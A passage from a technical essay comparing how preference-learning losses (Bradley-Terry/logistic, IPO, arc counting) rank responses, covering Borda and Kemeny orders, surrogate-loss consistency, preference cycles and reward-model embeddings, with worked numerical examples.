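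They also tested the result on a small synthetic problem, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss made it worth either twice its number or nothing, so its average value still equalled its number. By the definition of the Borda count, however, the option at 0.79 wins 89% of comparisons with a random rival and the option at 0.81 only about 46%. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count, not the average value.

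*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO's implicit rewards have the same order in the limit of many data points. As before, the policy's probabilities can be in a different order.

Switching to IPO's squared loss doesn't change the order either. If i's majority margin over j is m and the gap in its favour is g, the n comparisons between them have a total loss of

n × g^2 - m × g + n/4.

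Setting the slope to zero for every response, with K responses and an average reward of zero, gives

r(i) = (wins of i - losses of i) / (2 × n × K).

In the running example, the rewards are 6/60 = 0.10 for A, -4/60 = -0.07 for B and -2/60 = -0.03 for C. The order is again A, C, B. The scores that minimize the hinge loss instead put A one unit above B and C, which tie.

### Should B or C come second?

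Best-of-N sampling would pick A under either order, if A is among the responses. The order of B and C matters when the reference model almost never writes A, because the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference model then leaves a choice mainly between B and C. C has the higher fitted reward, although seven of ten annotators preferred B to C.

Someone who trusts the Bradley-Terry model could defend this outcome. Under that model, comparisons with A are also evidence about how B compares with C, and B lost 9 of 10 against A while C lost only 4. The direct evidence for B over C is weak, since ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time.

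This defence fails for a larger sample with the same shares. Chance could hardly explain a split of 700 to 300, but the fitted rewards would be the same, because multiplying every count by 100 doesn't move the minimum. With so much data, the cycle would also show that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong for these responses. It would then be hard to justify giving C to a user who has to choose between B and C.

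Even without assuming Bradley-Terry, C is the better choice for a developer who wants a response that does well against a randomly chosen rival, because its average win rate is 45% and B's is 40%. The two penalties measure different things, and the developer has to decide which one matters.

If a cycle is perfectly balanced, neither penalty singles out a winner. The three people from earlier ranked the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each response wins three of its six comparisons, so the logistic loss gives all three the same reward and the optimal policy stays at the reference model. Under arc counting, those three rankings tie at 4 violations each, and a developer who needs a single ranking must pick one arbitrarily. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) warn in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the tie in rewards is fragile in practice. Randomness in training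 would probably give one response a slightly higher reward, and the policy would then favour it for no good reason.

### A disagreement without a cycle

The two penalties can give different best responses even when the majorities are consistent. In a second example from Lanctot and colleagues, two of five voters rank the options A, B, C and the other three rank them C, A, B. Each ranking supplies three comparisons, for a total of 15.

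| Pair | Votes | Fitted share for the first option |
|---|---|---|
| C against A | 3 to 2 | 42% |
| C against B | 3 to 2 | 78% |
| A against B | 5 to 0 | 82% |

C is the Condorcet winner. The order C, A, B agrees with all three majorities and violates only the 4 minority judgements, so it is the Kemeny ranking. But A has the most wins, with 7 to C's 6 and B's 2. The Bradley-Terry rewards are 0.62 for A, 0.31 for C and -0.93 for B, and the resulting order, A, C, B, violates 5 comparisons. Lanctot and colleagues make this point about Elo, the chess rating system, which uses the same model.

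A leads because of its comparisons with B. All five voters prefer A to B, but only three prefer C to B, and A's two extra wins outweigh C's one-vote majority over A. If we refit the model without B, C leads A by log(3/2), or 0.41.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same votes, with colours as the options, to argue that RLHF can return the wrong answer. They consider C the natural choice for the group because three of the five people like it best. They also object that adding B reverses the order of A and C, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

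The case for A is that nobody ranks it last. Two voters rank it first and three rank it second, while two rank C last. If each step down a ranking were equally bad for everyone, A would be the better compromise, with an average rank of 1.6 against 1.8 for C. On this view, B is useful because its position shows how strongly voters feel about A and C. The two who prefer A to C rank B between them, while the three who prefer C to A rank B last.

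But how strongly the voters seem to feel depends on which third option they happened to see. Replace B with an option D, so that the three voters rank the options C, D, A and the other two rank them A, C, D. Everyone still has the same preference between A and C, but C now has 8 wins and A has 4, so the logistic loss puts C first. I find the case for C stronger if the third option was arbitrary, because then the order of A and C under the logistic loss is partly arbitrary too.

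The reversal can happen without a unanimous vote. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of judgements favour A, the Condorcet winner, over B, 60% favour A over C, and 90% favour B over C. A's average win rate is then 60% and B's is 65%, so the fitted rewards rank B first. With the same 60% majorities for A, this happens whenever B wins more than 80% of its comparisons with C.

### When annotators compare some pairs more often

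The Borda result assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often. The next table keeps the running example's observed shares at 90%, 70% and 60% and changes only the number of judgements per pair.

| Judgements on A-B, B-C, C-A | Rewards for A, B, C | Order, logistic loss | Order, arc counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.41, -0.28, -0.14 | A, C, B | A, B, C |
| 10, 20, 10 | 0.41, -0.08, -0.33 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
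| 10, 10, 30 | 0.14, -0.27, 0.14 | A and C tie, then B | C, A, B |

In the second row, annotators judged B against C twice as often. The logistic loss now puts B above C, although the share of people who prefer B has not changed. The extra judgements give the direct comparison more weight relative to B's losses against A.

Arc counting is also sensitive to the counts. In the third row, the majority margin of C over A has grown from 2 to 6, so violating the 7 to 3 majority for B over C now adds the smallest penalty, and C moves from last place to first. Developers could avoid this by counting shares instead of judgements, as in the weighted problem of Karpinski and Schudy, but a pair with one judgement would then count as much as a pair with a thousand. If the majorities cover every pair and form no cycle, the Kemeny ranking follows them and doesn't change with the counts as long as each majority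 stays on the same side.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study pairs in which both responses come independently from the same source, which produces some responses more often than others. Every response therefore meets the same mix of rivals. The fitted rewards follow a weighted Borda order, where a win against a common rival counts for more than a win against a rare one. The second row of the table corresponds to a source that produces A 20% of the time and B and C 40% each. If a response paired with itself counts as half a win, B's weighted win rate is 50% and C's is 44%. B is ahead of C whenever A makes up less than two sevenths of the source's responses.

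*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a general version of this dependence. If no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting rewards change with the distribution the responses are drawn from. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best-fitting rewards are the same for any distribution that covers the same responses, given enough data.

In that case the logistic loss can do better than a plain win rate. Suppose annotators prefer A to B by 3 to 2 and B to C by 20 to 10, and never compare A with C. B wins 63% of its comparisons (22 of 35) and A wins 60% (3 of 5), but B mostly faced the weak response C, while A faced only B. The Bradley-Terry fit matches both splits exactly and ranks A first. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that when annotators compare only some of the pairs, the Borda and Bradley-Terry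 rankings can differ even if the model holds.

When the model does not hold, the fitted rewards can be badly wrong about a rarely compared pair. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with responses a, b and c, where c appears in nearly all comparisons. A large majority likes c best and slightly prefers a to b, so that about 73% of its judgements between those two would favour a. A tiny minority strongly prefers b to both others. Because of this minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does. Since a and b are rarely compared with each other, the fit depends almost entirely on their results against c, and b gets the higher reward. As in the running example, the error matters most when the reference model rarely writes the best response, so the policy has to choose between the other two.

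Gölz and colleagues point out that many copies of c would have the same effect as drawing c more often. Even one copy can change the ranking. If we add a duplicate of C to the running example, with ten judgements per pair and an even split between the duplicates, the win totals are 17 for A, 15 for B and 14 for each C, which moves B above C. Arc counting still gives A, B, C here, but copies can change its ranking too. With two extra copies of A, C's majorities over the three versions of A have a combined margin of 6, which exceeds B's margin of 4 over C, so C moves to first place.

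Public leaderboards that rank language models by a Bradley-Terry fit face the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, users compare the answers of two anonymous models. Gölz and colleagues are concerned that it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines how much a model's rank can be raised by strategically choosing which other models to enter. It proposes a variant of the Borda count that gives the model at rank r a weight of 1/r, so weaker models count for less.

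Lanctot and colleagues tested the effect of uneven comparisons in simulated contests between 20 players whose true skill they knew. They matched players either at random or by skill, as many gaming sites do, so that similar players met more often. The Borda ranking was among the least accurate, especially with matching by skill. Elo was about as accurate as a smooth version of arc counting with random matching, but less accurate with matching by skill.

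## Can an easy loss stand in for counting violations?

In the running example, minimising the logistic loss gives an order that violates 14 comparisons, while the Kemeny ranking violates only 10. Developers who want fewer violations could search for the Kemeny ranking directly, but no known method always finds it quickly when there are many responses. They could also look for a surrogate loss, which is easy to minimise and whose minimum gives the Kemeny ranking. Most surrogates are convex, meaning their curve bends only upwards, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, proved that minimising the usual convex losses can fail to give the fewest violations, even with unlimited data.

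### Why a Kemeny ranking is hard to find

The proof of hardness starts from vertex cover. Given some points joined by lines, the task is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. Nobody knows a fast method that always works, and Richard Karp showed in 1972 that a fast method for feedback arc set would also give a fast method for vertex cover.

His construction replaces each point u with two responses, u1 and u2, and an arc from u1 to u2. For each line between u and v, it adds an arc from u2 to v1 and another from v2 to u1. Each line thus becomes a cycle from u1 to u2, v1, v2 and back to u1. Deleting the arc from u1 to u2 breaks every cycle through u, so it corresponds to choosing the point u. Deleting the arc from u2 to v1 never works better than deleting the one from v1 to v2, because every cycle through v1 uses the arc from v1 to v2.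 The smallest number of arcs to delete therefore equals the smallest number of points to choose.

Many pairs of responses in this graph have no arc between them. Karpinski and Schudy give each such pair two opposite arcs of weight 1/2. The pair then adds 1/2 to the total in either order, so it doesn't affect which ranking is best. The weighted problem is therefore hard even when the data cover every pair. Other researchers have proved that the problem stays hard with a single arc per pair, and that finding the Kemeny ranking is hard even with only four voters who each rank all the options.

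A nearly optimal ranking is easier to find if every pair has the same total weight. One method ranks the responses from fewest lost comparisons to most. Karpinski and Schudy cite a 2006 proof by Coppersmith and colleagues that this ranking violates at most five times as many comparisons as the Kemeny ranking. When annotators compare every pair equally often, this ranking is the Borda order, which the logistic loss also returns. The logistic loss therefore has the same guarantee, and its 14 violations in the running example are well within the limit of 50.

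Mathieu and Schudy found a more accurate method in 2007. For any fixed tolerance, such as 1%, it finds a ranking within that tolerance of the minimum. Its running time is polynomial in the number of responses, but such methods can still be impractically slow when the tolerance is small.

Karpinski and Schudy also give an algorithm that finds the exact minimum. Its running time is exponential in the square root of the lowest possible total penalty but polynomial in the number of responses, so it is fast when the comparisons are nearly consistent. It first sets aside every response that isn't in a cycle of three majorities. Some optimal ranking puts everything that beats such a response above it and everything it beats below it, which determines its position.

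### Where the difficulty arises in training

A prompt with nine responses has only 362,880 possible orders, so a computer can check them all in a moment. A faster method, which Karpinski and Schudy use in a restricted form, finds the best order of every subset of responses, starting with the smallest. This works because removing the last response from the best order leaves the others in their own best order. Nine responses have 512 subsets, and twenty have about a million, compared with 2.4 × 10^18 orders.

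Training a reward model is harder because the same parameters score responses to every prompt, so the responses to each prompt cannot be ranked independently. For example, a toy reward model might score a response as w times its length, where w is the only parameter. If annotators prefer the longer of two responses on one prompt and the shorter on another, each prompt has its own Kemeny ranking with no violations. But a positive w violates the second comparison, and a negative w violates the first.

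With one parameter, we can try both signs and count the violations. If the reward is a weighted sum of many features, each comparison rules out half of the possible weight settings, and we need a setting that violates the fewest comparisons. Duchi and colleagues say that minimising this kind of count is well known to be intractable. A neural network makes the search harder still, and the count has no useful gradient for training. Ranking the responses to each prompt perfectly in advance wouldn't solve this, because the model might be unable to reproduce all the rankings at once.

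### When a surrogate has the right minimum

A surrogate loss is consistent for a target loss if minimizing the average surrogate loss also minimizes the average target loss, whatever the distribution of judgements. The classic version, Fisher consistency, assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any response any score.

With two responses per prompt, ranking is binary classification, because the model only has to predict which response wins. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss is consistent for the error count exactly when it slopes downwards and has no kink at a gap of 0. The logistic, hinge and squared losses all meet this condition, so the gap that minimises each of them favours the response most people prefer whenever people are unevenly split.

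The loss max(0, -g) equals the size of the score gap g when a preference is violated and zero otherwise. It has a kink at 0 and can't stand in for counting violations, because its only minimum is a tie whenever people are neither unanimous nor evenly split.

With three responses, the reward gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so the three gaps can't be fitted independently. A loss that matches the majority preference when each pair is fitted alone can therefore contradict one of the majorities when all three pairs are fitted together.

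### Three responses are enough to break consistency

Duchi and colleagues had search engines in mind, where a query takes the place of a prompt and web pages take the place of responses. Each judgement is a set of weighted arcs that form no cycle, and the target is the total weight of the arcs that the scores violate. If every judgement is a single comparison of weight 1, the target is arc counting.

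Their first negative result follows from the NP-hardness of feedback arc set. Minimizing a consistent surrogate would give a ranking with the fewest violations. Computers can quickly get close to the minimum of most convex functions, which is enough here because the target can take only finitely many values. A consistent convex surrogate of this kind would therefore make feedback arc set quick to solve. That is impossible unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and few computer scientists believe this.

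This argument is weak for nine responses, because the problem becomes computationally hard only as the number of responses grows. But Duchi and colleagues also prove results that do not depend on this hardness, using counterexamples with only three responses.

These results hold even in a setting known as low-noise. In this setting, whenever majorities prefer i to j and j to k, the majority margin of i over k is at least the sum of the other two margins. This condition, a reversed triangle inequality, rules out cycles, so any ranking that follows the majorities is a Kemeny ranking and is easy to find.

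The condition is also stricter than the absence of cycles. In the earlier example with five voters, majorities prefer C to A, A to B and C to B. These preferences form no cycle, but C's margin over B is only 1, while the other two margins add up to 6.

Many losses apply one convex curve to the score gap of every comparison and add up the results, possibly with weights that depend on the strength of the judgement. The logistic, hinge and squared losses all do this. Duchi and colleagues prove that no such loss is consistent for the number of violations, even in the low-noise setting. One of their constructions corresponds to the following 100 judgements:

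| Pair | Judgements | Majority margin | Fitted gap, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 25 to 0 | 25 | 3.26 |
| B against C | 1 to 0 | 1 | -2.47 |
| A against C | 50 to 24 | 26 | 0.79 |

The low-noise condition holds, since 26 = 25 + 1. The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, and it violates only the 24 judgements for C over A. The logistic loss gives rewards of 1.35 for A, 0.56 for C and -1.91 for B. The resulting order, A, C, B, has 25 violations, because it also violates the one judgement for B over C.

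B ends up last because the pulls on it must balance. Its single comparison with C pulls it up with a strength of at most 1, so each of the 25 comparisons with A can push it down with a strength of at most 1/25. This requires A to be at least log 24, or 3.18, above B. The 24 people who preferred C to A keep the gap between A and C at about 0.8, so B must be below C.

More data in the same proportions would not help. With a million judgements, all ten thousand people who compared B with C would prefer B, but the logistic loss would still rank C first.

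However, the order A, C, B has only one extra violation in a hundred. Consistency is all-or-nothing, so proving a loss inconsistent does not show that it does badly in typical cases.

The example also depends on how unevenly annotators compared the pairs. If they compare every pair equally often and the low-noise condition holds, the logistic loss returns a Kemeny ranking. This is because, when a majority prefers i to j, the low-noise condition makes i's margin over any third response at least as large as j's, so i has more wins in total and gets a higher reward. The running example shows that equal counts are not enough without the low-noise condition.

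Duchi and colleagues prove that convex losses that require a larger gap for a stronger preference, as Llama 2's loss did, are also inconsistent in the low-noise setting. Subtracting 1 from every gap in the example makes the error slightly worse, putting B 2.87 below C instead of 2.47.

### Combining judgements before applying a loss

To fix this, Duchi and colleagues propose combining the judgements on a query before applying the loss. In one version, opposite judgements cancel, so each pair keeps a single arc from the majority's choice to the other response, weighted by the majority margin. The example then has arcs of weight 25 from A to B, 1 from B to C and 26 from A to C. The 24 judgements for C over A no longer keep C's score close to A's, and minimising the loss gives the order A, B, C.

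Duchi and colleagues prove that this version is consistent whenever the majorities form no cycle, a weaker requirement than low noise. The convex curve must never rise and must slope downwards at 0, so the logistic and hinge losses qualify but the squared loss does not.

Cancelling opposite judgements also removes the information about how close each vote was. In the example, none of the remaining arcs belongs to a cycle, so every gap now grows without limit under the logistic loss. The optimal gap would be infinite for a 51 to 49 majority, just as it is for a unanimous one. The order is correct, but these rewards would drive an RLHF policy far from the reference model unless something else kept the rewards finite.

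If the majorities form a cycle, the method may or may not find the Kemeny ranking. It does in the running example, where the margins are 8, 4 and 2 and minimizing the combined logistic loss gives A, B, C, with gaps of 1.33 and 0.32. With margins of 100, 10 and 9 around the same cycle, it gives A, C, B, which has ten more violations than A, B, C.

The remedy also needs many judgements on the same query, because Duchi and colleagues average the loss over groups of k such judgements. Their guarantee requires k to grow with the dataset, for example more slowly than the square root of the number of judgements, and popular queries must come up often enough to fill the groups. With k = 1, there is nothing to cancel, and the combined loss is the ordinary loss.

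Language-model datasets are close to that case, since they typically contain only one comparison of any given pair of responses. A reward model learns from similar prompts together, but its training loss is a sum over individual judgements, and opposite judgements do not cancel in that sum.

Duchi and colleagues tested the idea of combining judgements, using Bing searches that each had about 100 results with existing relevance scores. They used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these scores into between 200,000 and 1.6 million artificial comparisons, an average of at least 20 per search. They then trained linear scoring functions with either the ordinary logistic loss or a squared-error loss on scores that combined k comparisons. The logistic loss did better for small k, but the combined method did better for larger k, and its lead grew with the amount of data.

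The experiment measured success by a score that gives most weight to the top of the list, and the combined loss was consistent for that score. The result therefore supports matching the loss to the target when data are plentiful, but the experiment did not measure how many comparisons each method violated.

Another approach avoids inconsistency by giving up scores for individual items. In *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses*, Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2018) study a squared-error method that is consistent for any target with finitely many possible predictions and labels. They include pairwise disagreement, but with relevance grades instead of comparisons. For this target, the method learns one number per pair of items (36 for nine items), then searches for the ranking with the lowest predicted disagreement. That search is a feedback arc set problem, so the hard computation happens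 during prediction instead of training.

This may be feasible in best-of-N sampling, because even sixteen responses have only 65,536 subsets to check. But the method returns a ranking, so reinforcement learning would still need a way to turn the ranks into rewards.

### Guarantees for models that cannot choose every score

Fisher consistency assumes a model that can give any response any score, which no real network can do. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) develops H-consistency bounds for a restricted class of models in binary and multi-class classification. These bounds limit how far a model's error rate can be above the lowest in the class, given how far its surrogate loss is above the lowest surrogate loss in the class.

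Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, apply this approach to reward models and DPO. They target the share of comparisons that the model violates, which is the arc count divided by the number of comparisons. They prove that no useful bound exists if three conditions hold: the class of models can order any pair either way, it includes a model that scores everything equally, and for some pairs, such as near-synonyms, every model in the class gives an extremely small score gap.

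Suppose everyone prefers one of two near-synonyms, but no model can score them more than 0.01 apart. The best model has a logistic loss of 0.688. A model that scores everything equally has a loss of 0.693, which is only about 0.005 higher. But under the tie rule that Mohri and Zhong use, its tie can count as an error, in which case its error rate is 100% while the best model's is 0%.

This problem is milder than the one in the three-response example, where even the exact minimum gives the wrong order. Here, only a model that falls slightly short of the minimum can get the order wrong. It is also debatable whether a mistake between near-synonyms should count as much as any other.

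Mohri and Zhong do obtain a useful bound for classes in which every model separates the scores of every pair by at least some minimum gap. The excess error rate is then at most the excess logistic loss divided by that minimum, provided the score already includes DPO's beta. With a minimum gap of 2, for instance, an excess loss of 0.1 allows at most 5 percentage points of extra violations. The bound relies on a violation adding exactly the score gap to the loss, compared with ordering the pair correctly by the same gap, so a larger minimum gap makes every violation add more loss.

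Neural networks cannot normally meet this requirement. Their scores change continuously with the input, so if a network scores one response higher in some contexts and the other higher in others, the gap between the two scores passes through zero in between.

The bound also measures excess loss relative to the lowest loss achievable on each pair separately. In the three-response example, fitting each pair separately could bring the total loss down towards 46.6, but no single set of rewards can bring it below 50.1. Even a perfectly trained model therefore has an excess of 3.5 over the hundred judgements. The bound allows extra violations at that excess, so it does not contradict the results of Duchi and colleagues.

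A simpler guarantee needs no minimum gap. Every violation has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, so the number of violations is at most the total loss divided by 0.69. If the labels are consistent and the model can fit them all, training can bring the total loss below 0.69, which rules out violations. The guarantee is weak when the labels contradict each other. In the running example, the lowest total loss is 19.85, which guarantees only that the model violates at most 28 of the 30 comparisons.

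To improve such guarantees, Mohri and Zhong subtract a required gap from the score gap before applying the loss, which raises the minimum loss from a violation. Their training method, SA-DPO, requires larger gaps between responses that differ more in meaning, so near-synonyms need only a small gap. They report that it outperformed DPO and SimPO (which uses a fixed required gap) and had a 58.5% head-to-head win rate for text quality. These results do not show that SA-DPO violates fewer comparisons. In the three-response example, a fixed required gap of 1 made the result worse.

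Their analysis also gives tighter guarantees for steep losses than for ones that level off as the 0-1 count does. Suppose the required gap is 3, but the model can reach a gap of at most 2, and does so in the right direction on every pair. The guaranteed upper limit on the violation rate is 12.5% for the cube of the hinge loss, 43% for the logistic loss and 77% for a sigmoid-shaped loss that levels off. The true violation rate is zero in all three cases, so these figures don't show which loss orders responses best.

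### Is the number of violations the right target?

Mohri and Zhong call the violation count the true objective of preference learning. It is a natural choice for a developer who judges a reward model by how often it picks the preferred response in new comparisons. For that developer, inconsistency is a real fault because, however much data the model gets, it can be less accurate than another model with the same freedom to set scores.

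A developer who wants responses with a high average win rate should be estimating the Borda order. When every pair is equally common, the logistic loss is consistent for that order, while a Kemeny ranking can still get it wrong however much data is collected. For this developer, the same kind of consistency argument would weigh against arc counting.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the logistic loss recovers the true rewards up to a constant, given enough data. Under this model, a majority always prefers a response with a higher reward to one with a lower reward, so ordering responses by reward gives a Kemeny ranking, which minimizes violations.

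Duchi and colleagues also allow methods other than counting violations. Their list of ways to combine judgements includes the Borda count and a method based on Bradley-Terry log-odds. They argue that the person who designs the procedure is responsible for deciding whether the resulting scores reflect what the population thinks.

Their results weaken Tang and colleagues' analogy with binary classification, in which the logistic loss is a smooth replacement for the 0-1 count. The analogy holds for two responses per prompt if the model can set the gap freely. With three responses, a developer who prefers the logistic loss to arc counting needs another reason, such as the Bradley-Terry assumption or an interest in average win rates.

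## How common are preference cycles, and what does a single score lose?

A scalar reward can rank every pair of options as the majority does only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. Matching the exact preference shares requires a stricter condition. When the data don't meet these conditions, the reward disagrees with some of the data whichever penalty a developer uses, but the penalty affects how large the disagreement is and which comparisons it falls on.

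### Why scores cannot fit a cycle

The score gaps around any loop of responses add up to zero. For three responses,

(r(A) - r(B)) + (r(B) - r(C)) + (r(C) - r(A)) = 0,

because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each gap equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p / (1 - p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the first response. The log-odds around every loop must therefore add up to zero too.

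*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a simple example of a preference cycle. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Each preference has log-odds of log 2, so the sum around the loop (the cycle sum) is 3 log 2, or 2.08. No rewards can fit all three shares. In the running example, the cycle sum is log 9 + log(7/3) + log(3/2), or 3.45.

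Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that non-zero cycle sums are the only obstacle to a single reward score, as long as a chain of comparisons links every response to every other. If every cycle sum is zero, we can give one response a reward of 0 and find any other response's reward by adding the log-odds along a path of comparisons between them. Every path gives the same reward, because two paths that gave different rewards would form a cycle with a non-zero sum.

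Respecting the majorities is easier than matching the exact percentages. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that if no pair is tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. In the earlier example, 60% of judgements favour A over B, 60% favour A over C and 90% favour B over C. The order A, B, C agrees with all three majorities, so arc counting has no conflict to resolve. But the cycle sum is 0.41 + 2.20 - 0.41 = 2.20, not zero, so no set of scores matches all three percentages, and minimising the logistic loss ranks B above A.

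### Separating the cyclic part

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, split comparison data into a part that scores can represent and a part they can't. The method starts with a number for each compared pair, such as the log-odds. Least squares then finds the scores whose differences are closest to these numbers, and the remainder is the cyclic part. With equal weight on each pair, the running example splits as follows.

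| Pair | Observed log-odds | Part that scores can represent | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| B over C | 0.85 | -0.30 | 1.15 |
| C over A | 0.41 | -0.74 | 1.15 |

The cyclic part is the cycle sum divided equally among the three pairs. The scores are 0.60 for A, -0.15 for C and -0.45 for B, the same order as in the logistic fit. Xing shows that the two fits become nearly identical as all the shares approach 50%.

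The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the observed log-odds (1.74 + 3.97 = 5.71), so the cyclic part accounts for 69% of the total. This percentage depends on the scale, and is 78% if we start from each pair's share minus 1/2 instead of its log-odds. On that scale, the scores are exactly the rewards that IPO returns, because minimizing IPO's squared loss is the same least-squares problem.

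Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part into a locally cyclic part, which comes from loops of three responses, and a globally cyclic part, which comes from longer loops that cannot be divided into triangles of compared pairs. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D. These data contain no triangles, so the inconsistency is entirely global. If annotators have compared every pair, any longer loop can be divided into triangles, and the global part is zero.

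This division helps show which parts of a ranking to trust. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, food lovers have no consensus on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistency is mostly local, so a ranking would separate the two groups reliably, but its order within each group would mean little. Similarly, a reward model could reliably separate good answers from bad ones but order the good ones arbitrarily.

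Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, but least squares is fast even for many responses, so a developer can use it to measure how cyclic a dataset is.

### What each penalty leaves over

To compare the penalties, we can take the lowest total penalty that a single set of scores can reach and subtract the total from fitting each pair separately. The difference is the extra penalty caused by forcing all the responses onto one scale.

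Under arc counting, the excess of a single cycle of three responses equals its smallest majority margin, which is 2 in the running example.

Under the logistic loss, fitting each pair separately gives a total of 16.09, and the best single set of rewards gives 19.85. The excess is 3.76, or 0.125 per comparison. It depends on the square of the cycle sum, for the following reason. Near its minimum, the average loss on a pair rises by about p(1 - p)/2 times the squared error in the gap. The three errors must add up to the cycle sum C, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each is C/3. If every share is close to 50%, p(1 - p) is about 1/4, so the excess per comparison is about

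(1/8) × (C/3)^2.

Xing proves that, in general, the excess is about one eighth of the weighted average of the squared cyclic part. For the cycle with shares of two thirds, this formula gives 0.060, and the true excess is 0.057. For the running example, whose shares are further from 50%, it gives 0.165, and the true excess is 0.125.

The two penalties can disagree about which of two cycles is worse. The next table assumes 100 judgements on each pair.

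| Shares for A over B, B over C, C over A | Excess, logistic loss | Excess, arc counting |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, 99%, 51% | 95 | 2 |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 6 | 20 |

Arc counting can resolve the first cycle by overruling the 51 to 49 majority, which adds two violations. Under the logistic loss, matching both 99% shares would put A far above C, which fits poorly because 51 of 100 people prefer C. The best fit therefore predicts 67% for both of the 99% shares and predicts that 81% of people prefer A to C. In the second cycle, arc counting must overrule a 60% majority, while the logistic loss gives all three responses the same reward and so predicts 50% where the observed share is 60%.

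Neither penalty removes the cycle. Arc counting concentrates the error on the majority preference with the smallest penalty for overruling it, while the logistic loss spreads the error over every pair in the cycle.

### How the model's representation can hide a cycle

A reward model first turns a response into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then computes the reward from that list. Two responses with the same embedding get the same reward. Dong and colleagues use this to split the excess logistic loss into two parts:

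- The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical.
- The agreement cost comes from the preferences that remain visible after this merging but that no single set of scores can fit.

In their example, the three responses in the two-thirds cycle are described by two yes-or-no features, with values (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. A model that uses only the first feature treats A and C as the same response. A beats B in two thirds of their comparisons and C beats B in one third, so the merged response beats B in half, and the cycle disappears. The agreement cost is then zero and the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison. A model that uses both features has no embedding loss, but the whole cycle remains and the agreement cost is 0.057.

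The total is the same in both cases. More generally, replacing an embedding with a richer one that keeps all its information cannot raise the lowest possible loss, because any reward computed from the simpler embedding can also be computed from the richer one. Hiding a cycle from the model therefore does not reduce the lowest possible loss.

Dong and colleagues nevertheless argue that an embedding with an intermediate level of detail can be best. They prove a lower bound on each part of the excess. As the embedding gets richer, the bound on the embedding loss falls and the bound on the agreement cost rises. The bound on the agreement cost is 1/18 of the average of C^2 × p(1 - p) over random triples, where p is the share in the triple's most lopsided pair. In the running example, this guarantees an excess of only 0.02 per comparison, about a sixth of the true figure.

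The proof also assumes that the reward never predicts a more lopsided split than the observed one. The logistic fit in the running example breaks this assumption, since it predicts that 63% of people prefer A to C, while the observed split is 60 to 40 in favor of C.

The excess divides the same way for DPO, with the implicit reward replacing the reward. The limit on the embedding loss in the DPO theorem is four times the one for reward models, but the inequality behind both supports only the smaller figure.

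Dong and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic preferences and three real datasets: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi types (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). They used pretrained text encoders to turn the jokes, sushi and dialogues into embeddings, and varied the number of dimensions. With more dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, for both reward models and DPO. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They plot the results as curves without stating the values, so the size of the effect is unclear.

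The rising agreement cost fits the theory, but if each embedding keeps the information in the smaller ones, the later rise in the total needs another explanation, which may be that the rewards were imperfectly fitted. For DPO, Dong and colleagues kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group of merged responses, which did not guarantee the best reward for each embedding.

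They also asked whether a developer could find a good level of detail by repeatedly retraining the embedding and the reward on responses from the updated policy. They proved that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next. In ten rounds on synthetic data, the total excess rose. Their update always favours high-reward responses and has no fixed reference model to pull the policy back, so the policy can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward. Standard RLHF does use a fixed reference model, which limits how far this result carries over.

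### When cycles become almost certain

Liu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of labellers, three or more, the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a result about a growing number of labellers rather than responses.

In a simple version of the argument, each labeller picks a ranking completely at random. Three labellers can rank three responses in 6^3 = 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. With unlimited labellers, the figure rises only to 8.8%. But more responses make cycles much more likely. Even with three labellers, nine responses contain three separate groups of three, each with an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 16%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%.

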